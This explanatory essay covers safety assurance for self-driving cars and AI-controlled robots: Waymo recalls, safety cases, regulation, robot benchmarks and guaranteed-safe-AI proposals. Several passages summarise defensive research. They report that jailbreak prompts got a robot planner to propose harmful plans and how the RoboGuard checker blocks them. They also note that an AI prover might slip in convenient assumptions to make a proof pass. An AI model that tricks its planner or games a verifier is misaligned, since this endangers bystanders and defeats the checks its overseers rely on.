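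Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the other recall followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

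In ISO 21448's terms, freeway construction zones had been a known hazard since April, and the June update was meant to make them safe. But "construction zone" covers many scenarios. A car that recognises a closed ramp may still drive between cones to avoid something else, and a line of police cars may have no cones. Engineers who treat the whole category as known may stop looking for dangerous cases within it.

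A fix can also fail in scenarios that engineers have described precisely. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses whose red lights were flashing. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

The DMV's decision doesn't contradict Waymo's low crash rate, because that rate excludes freeways and wouldn't reflect a car driving through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Banning the cars from every freeway is a blunt remedy, but it is easy to enforce. A ban limited to closed lanes would have relied on the cars' ability to recognize those lanes, which had just failed.

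### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lets engineers combine proofs, tests and mileage, none of which is enough alone. A small, invented fragment for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On stone pavements in its service area, the robot hits fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the stationary obstacles in its path. |
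| Argument | The robot can hit an obstacle only if it detects the obstacle too late or brakes too weakly. Both are rare enough to meet the claim. |
| Evidence from proof | If the robot detects an obstacle 2 metres away, starts braking within 0.2 seconds and slows by at least 1.5 metres per second each second, it stops in time. |
| Evidence from tests | The robot detected the obstacle in time in all 3,000 trial approaches. It braked hard enough in all 200 braking tests on dry and wet stone. |
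| Evidence from operation | The robot made 5,000 kilometres of supervised deliveries without a collision. |
| Assumption | **The obstacles and surfaces in use are like those in the tests. No proof supplies this step.** |

The proof covers every speed up to the robot's maximum, but only if the figures for detection and braking are right. The tests support those figures for the surfaces and obstacles that engineers chose. The deliveries help to check the figures on real streets, which contain things the engineers didn't choose. But if all the deliveries took place in summer, they don't show whether the figures hold on streets covered with autumn leaves.

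Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with linked boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe its use for the underwater vehicle that follows pipes. The vehicle's developers broke its mission of following the pipe and avoiding obstacles into smaller claims. They also used bowtie diagrams, which typically show an accident's possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers meant to stop each.

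### Keeping the argument current

A safety case can go out of date when the software, the streets or the evidence changes. Engineers still maintain most safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of this work.

One example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. If the radiation exceeds a lower threshold, the robot slows down. If it exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. Engineers use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate figures such as the robot's chance of completing a mission. When the properties they check or the results change, a software tool rewrites the matching part of the safety case. For instance, if a new battery figure lowered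 the calculated chance of success from 97% to 93%, the tool would put the new number beside the claim it supports.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also want to connect the argument to the working robot. A monitor would check each assumption about the sensors or controls. A claim would be marked "reopened" if one of its assumptions was violated or if a confidence score fell below a limit, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and how much the claim matters for safety.

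Only the part used during design exists so far, and engineers still have to link the results of the other verification tool by hand. The automatic part keeps the argument consistent with the model, but the model may no longer match the nuclear store. Reopening a claim also depends on noticing that something went wrong. If a Waymo car fails to recognise a closed lane, it can't report that it has entered one. Someone has to discover the error, perhaps from a recording or a call from the police.

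### Do safety cases confirm what their authors want to show?

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

A British accident supports her criticism. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In his official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

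Defenders reply that engineers filling in a checklist can be just as biased, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. In the delivery robot's fragment, for example, a critic could point out that 200 braking tests without a failure show only that weak braking happens less than 1.5% of the time, by the 3/n rule, while the claim allows fewer than 1 collision in 1,000. The engineers would need many more braking tests, or a physical reason why wet stone can't be slipperier than the stone they tested.

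Some methods build this criticism into the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, the writers list reasons why a claim might be false and try to rule out each one. The more reasons they rule out, the more confidence the claim deserves. This makes bad news harder to ignore, but the method covers only the doubts that someone has raised. It probably works best if some of the doubts come from people who don't work for the developer. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, in part by making them shorter and easier to understand.

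### What approval requires

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves in traffic for long periods. It covers automated lane keeping and specifies an operational design domain. Drivers may use the system only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. Regulators originally limited its speed to 60 kilometres per hour and later raised the limit to 130.

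The regulation requires the system to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance defines "preventable" using a model of a careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 kilometres per hour, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow. The automated system must avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. As in Mobileye's rules, people chose these numbers, and their choice determines which collisions count as the car's fault.

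In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a broader text on automated driving systems. It calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audited safety management system, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. Because it covers many kinds of vehicle and road, it relies more on the manufacturer's argument and less on fixed figures.

The United States does not require comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA's report on the June recall lists no federal standard that Waymo's cars had violated. NHTSA can still require a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, but by then the vehicle is usually on the road.

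States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* distinguishes between original, renewed and modified testing permit applications so that each has its own requirements. Waymo also needs the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve its passenger safety plan, and must submit an updated version if a change in its operations would materially affect the plan. To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

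California's new rules also let emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter, Sierra Daily News reports. Any car already inside must leave. A car can then use its map to avoid an event it might fail to recognise, but only once an official has declared the zone and the company has sent it to its cars.

Aviation is moving more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not those that keep learning in service. Developers must define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the aircraft, show that their data represent that domain adequately, and estimate how much worse the component might perform on new data. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.

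For a network that recognises runways, developers might sort the data by distance, light, weather and type of runway, and check that every combination has enough images. These checks partly replace DO-178C's line-by-line tracing of code to requirements. But the data can pass every check with no images of fresh snow beside a cleared runway if nobody listed that as a condition.

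## Robots given open-ended tasks in unfamiliar places

A network that recognises runways has one job, so its developers can at least try to list the conditions it will work in. A household robot driven by a general-purpose AI model takes instructions in ordinary language, and its developers don't know in advance what it will be asked to do or where. If its owner asks it to clear the table in a kitchen its developers have never seen, it has to work out that yesterday's newspaper is rubbish but a child's drawing isn't.

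This leaves both parts of Russell and colleagues' theorem form incomplete. The requirements, ψ, depend on an instruction the robot hasn't received yet, and the assumptions, φ, depend on a house that nobody has measured. Statistical guarantees don't solve this, because they apply only to tasks and places like those in the trials, and nobody knows what owners will ask for or how often.

Robot companies regularly find variables they had not accounted for. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface, but a high-friction carpet tripped it up. Another company had tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real people didn't always do this, and the small difference greatly affected the robot's performance.

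### What these robots can do

The large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts or human operators, according to Epoch AI. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest alternative, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins into trays in the order each vehicle needed, with a success rate of 96%. If that figure is per bracket, a robot that handles 500 brackets in a shift gets about 20 wrong.

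The robot in the factory pilot had one task and its developers had given the model extra training, so the pilot was far from open-ended. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Parada says that developers have to choose between accuracy in particular scenarios and a broad range of tasks. Results from the Chinese company X Square Robot are consistent with this trade-off. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports that the company's model completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on real robots without training for the individual tasks, but the company adapted the model before using it to sort parcels for a customer.

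Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model wrote code to control the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored episodes, and the room, lighting, layout and task details changed each time.

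The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes that involved walking past packages, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 21 of the other 60. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Even a perfect score on a task is limited evidence, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

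In an extra experiment described in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong), the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile. Seven of the nine, including Astra, still broke it at least once. Telling a model about a requirement therefore doesn't ensure that the robot will meet it.

The test also needed precise requirements that owners would never think to specify. "Water every potted plant" counted as a success only if each pot received at least 60 millilitres and the robot spilled no more than 20% of the water. Those thresholds make the task measurable, but they may not suit every plant, since 60 millilitres may be too much for a cactus.

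Longer tasks are harder. On Robots' Last Exam, a test published in November 2026, none of nine models controlling a simulated robot body completed any of 16 full workflows, such as preparing a drink. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five when it could control free-floating grippers instead. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared state. At that success rate, five steps in a row would all succeed only about 6% of the time.

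An average score can't replace a list of operating conditions, because it depends on which tasks the testers chose. GPT-6 Astra briefly led another benchmark, RoboDojo, by doing very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots points out that a couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

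The control software between the model and the robot also affects performance. In a physical experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, changing only this software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Test results therefore apply to a model together with its control software, and changing either may invalidate them. Even 4 minutes is slow, and a person could walk into the room while the model is still choosing its next command. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, which also adds delay. The delivery robot travels 1.5 metres for every second it waits for an answer, so it would need a fast program on board to decide when to brake.

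### Checking a plan against rules for one place

Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. This division also helps verifiers, because the model's output is then a plan made of a few named actions, which a program can check.

Several research groups have translated a user's instruction into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and then checked that the robot's plan satisfies the resulting formula. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, point out that this proves the robot does what the user asked, so it doesn't protect against a malicious user. Their checker, RoboGuard, takes its requirements from the robot's designers instead.

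The designers give RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the actions available to the planner. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it explores. RoboGuard then works in four steps:

1. A second language model reads the rules and the current map, and writes temporal-logic formulas about that particular place.
2. A program turns the planner's proposed plan into a sequence of actions in the same notation.
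3. The program converts the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of permitted and forbidden steps, and follows the plan through it.
4. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

Suppose a user orders the robot to run into somebody, and the map shows a person in region 2. The second model might write the formula "always, not `goto(region_2)`". A plan to go to region 1 and then region 2 violates this formula at its second step, so the robot doesn't carry out the plan. The second model never receives the user's messages, so it is harder for the user to manipulate that model.

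Ravichandran and colleagues proved that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They tested it with 70 harmful requests, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. With prompts designed to get round the planner's safety training, the unguarded planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of simulated trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could read its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, 35 harmful requests all succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. By the 3/n rule, 35 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9%, and these were rewordings of seven requests, so they are weaker evidence than 35 independent requests would be.

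Given the theorem, the remaining failures came from the formulas. For example, the second model sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to write formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random. The logical check was the same each time, so the difference came from the translation into formulas. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is far behind today's models, so current systems probably make fewer of these mistakes. But nobody has proved that a formula matches what the designers meant by "do not harm anyone".

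RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula to protect them. It wrote one after the robot explored, detected a person and added them to the map. If the robot had missed the person, RoboGuard would have approved the plan to drive through that spot. As in belief-based verification, the proof covers decisions based on what the robot has recorded. But in belief-based verification, people write the requirements and can examine them before the robot is used, whereas RoboGuard writes new formulas for each map and may apply them without human review.

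Google DeepMind uses a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to supervise its robot's decisions. The company tested it with about 1,500 prompts meant to trick a robot into dangerous actions. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8%, while Infobae reports 99.5%. Even at the higher rate, seven or eight prompts would work, and an attacker would need only one of them to make a robot act dangerously.

Plans made of named actions also leave out much of what can go wrong. `goto(kitchen)` is the same action whether the robot carries a cup of coffee slowly or so fast that it spills. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on how things move.

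### Filters inside a learned model

Reachability analysis does deal with motion, but it normally needs equations, and nobody has good ones for sweets sliding out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned both the motion and the meaning of "failure" from recordings. Their method starts from a standard formula:

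V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the current state and f(s, a) is the next state after action a. The margin ℓ(s) is negative if a failure has already happened. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always chooses the best action, so a negative V(s) means failure is unavoidable.

For example, suppose a robot has pulled up one corner of a bag too fast. Nothing has spilled yet, and the margin is 2. If the robot slows down, V in the next state is −1, and if it tilts the bag back, V is −0.5. V now is −0.5, the smaller of 2 and −0.5. The sweets will spill whatever the robot does, so a filter that intervened only after the first one fell would be too late.

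Nakamura and colleagues replaced s with a list of numbers that a world model computes from camera images. They replaced f with the world model's predictions, and ℓ with a classifier trained on images of safe and failed states. They used reinforcement learning to approximate V from sequences that the world model predicted, so the robot didn't have to cause more spills while learning the filter. The robot follows its usual controller while V is positive, and a safety policy takes over when V turns negative, much as in Simplex.

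The method produced an accurate monitor, with an F1 score of 0.984 out of 1, where both missed dangers and false alarms lower the score. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled a bag of Skittles, and it still worked when the researchers changed the bag's colour and the background.

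Nakamura and colleagues explain that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, so none of this proves anything about the bag itself. In one test, they limited the predicted sequences to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, because longer ones might drift too far from the recordings.

A world model may also predict a safe outcome because it has never encountered the dangerous one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that such errors can make a safety filter miss even kinds of failure it has learned to recognise. A filter can treat high uncertainty as a danger in itself, but this helps only if the model's estimated uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions.

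Someone also has to specify the requirement. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user do this during operation with an image of what the robot must avoid. This suits open-ended tasks, because an owner could show the robot a photograph of a spill instead of defining one. The filter then has to determine which other situations resemble the photograph. If it shows coffee on a white tablecloth, the owner probably wants the robot to avoid any spill on any surface, but one image doesn't establish that.

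### Guaranteed safe AI

These filters have rough versions of three components that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) wanted to make much more rigorous. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should supply:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
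- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Seshia, Russell, Tegmark and Wing, has the same structure as Seshia and colleagues' question of whether system S satisfies property Φ in environment E. It is more ambitious because it is meant to cover general-purpose AI, including systems that could cause catastrophes. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much they justify trust. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom, well below a model that experts have examined in full.

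Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will have world models good enough for the threats that matter most. One example in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order and is proven unable to make anything dangerous. The proof would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence would do in a human body, and biologists can't reliably predict that even for a single cell. Dickson adds that a proof about a real place needs accurate data on its starting conditions. Somebody would also have to keep inspecting the equipment, because parts wear out and people tamper with them.

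Seshia and colleagues had already raised a similar doubt about driverless cars in traffic, and a kitchen isn't obviously easier.

Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can give ranges instead of exact values and allow for unpredictable behaviour. The ground-robot proof, for example, covers any obstacle movement up to a top speed. A system could also check its observations against the model and switch to a fallback when they disagree. Engineers can start with uses where good models already exist.

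The first reply works best for requirements that don't depend on the task. Suppose engineers limit a robot arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms to 0.25 metres per second near people. Its kinetic energy is at most 0.125 joules, about as much as an apple gains in a fall of 13 centimetres. Engineers can prove that the controller keeps to this limit, if the speed sensors and motors work as assumed, without knowing anything about the kitchen or the instruction. But a slow arm can still tip over a pan of boiling water. To prove that it never will, engineers need a model of pans, and if they make the model cautious enough to cover every pan, they might have to forbid the robot to touch the stove.

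As with the other monitors described, the warning to switch to a fallback may come too late. Starting with well-understood uses is sensible, but these include few open-ended robots, so much of Dickson's point still holds. His objection therefore seems right about a complete guarantee for a household robot. Guarantees about speed, force or forbidden areas are still useful, because a robot with them is safer than one without them.

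Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing the idea on a larger scale. It launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, AI that can use them, and trial applications in areas such as energy networks. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only when a proof shows that the action is acceptably safe. Energy networks are a more promising place to start than kitchens, because engineers built them, understand their physics and already measure much of what happens in them.

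### When proofs become cheap

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the proving, and it now can. In November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has verified the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

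Proofs about software, such as seL4's, tend to be long more than conceptually difficult, and AI will probably make them much less work as well. Engineers could then verify the parts they have left out because of the effort, such as seL4's start-up code or the unverified layers that contained most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found. They could also use more detailed environment models. When a bound turned out to be wrong, they could change it and have a new proof the same day. A robot might even request a new proof for each job, based on its map of the room.

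When proofs are easy to produce, it is more important to read what they prove. A checker such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the conclusion is useful. An AI system that has to produce a proof might succeed by adding a convenient assumption, such as that every obstacle stands still. Engineers can check one theorem about a braking controller for such assumptions, but if a robot generates a new theorem for every instruction, hardly anyone will read them. A second AI system could read them instead, but it could also make mistakes.

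AI can also help engineers build and test environment models. Infobae reports that Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene and to investigate why tasks failed. An AI system could suggest variables that engineers have overlooked, such as the winter sun, and design experiments to measure them. This may make the empirical work much faster. But simulations made from the same scene can all have the same wrong value for friction.

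A prover can work out in moments how quickly the brakes must slow the delivery robot to stop it within 2 metres. The engineers then know what to measure and how accurately, but they still have to take the measurement by braking the robot on fallen leaves in November.
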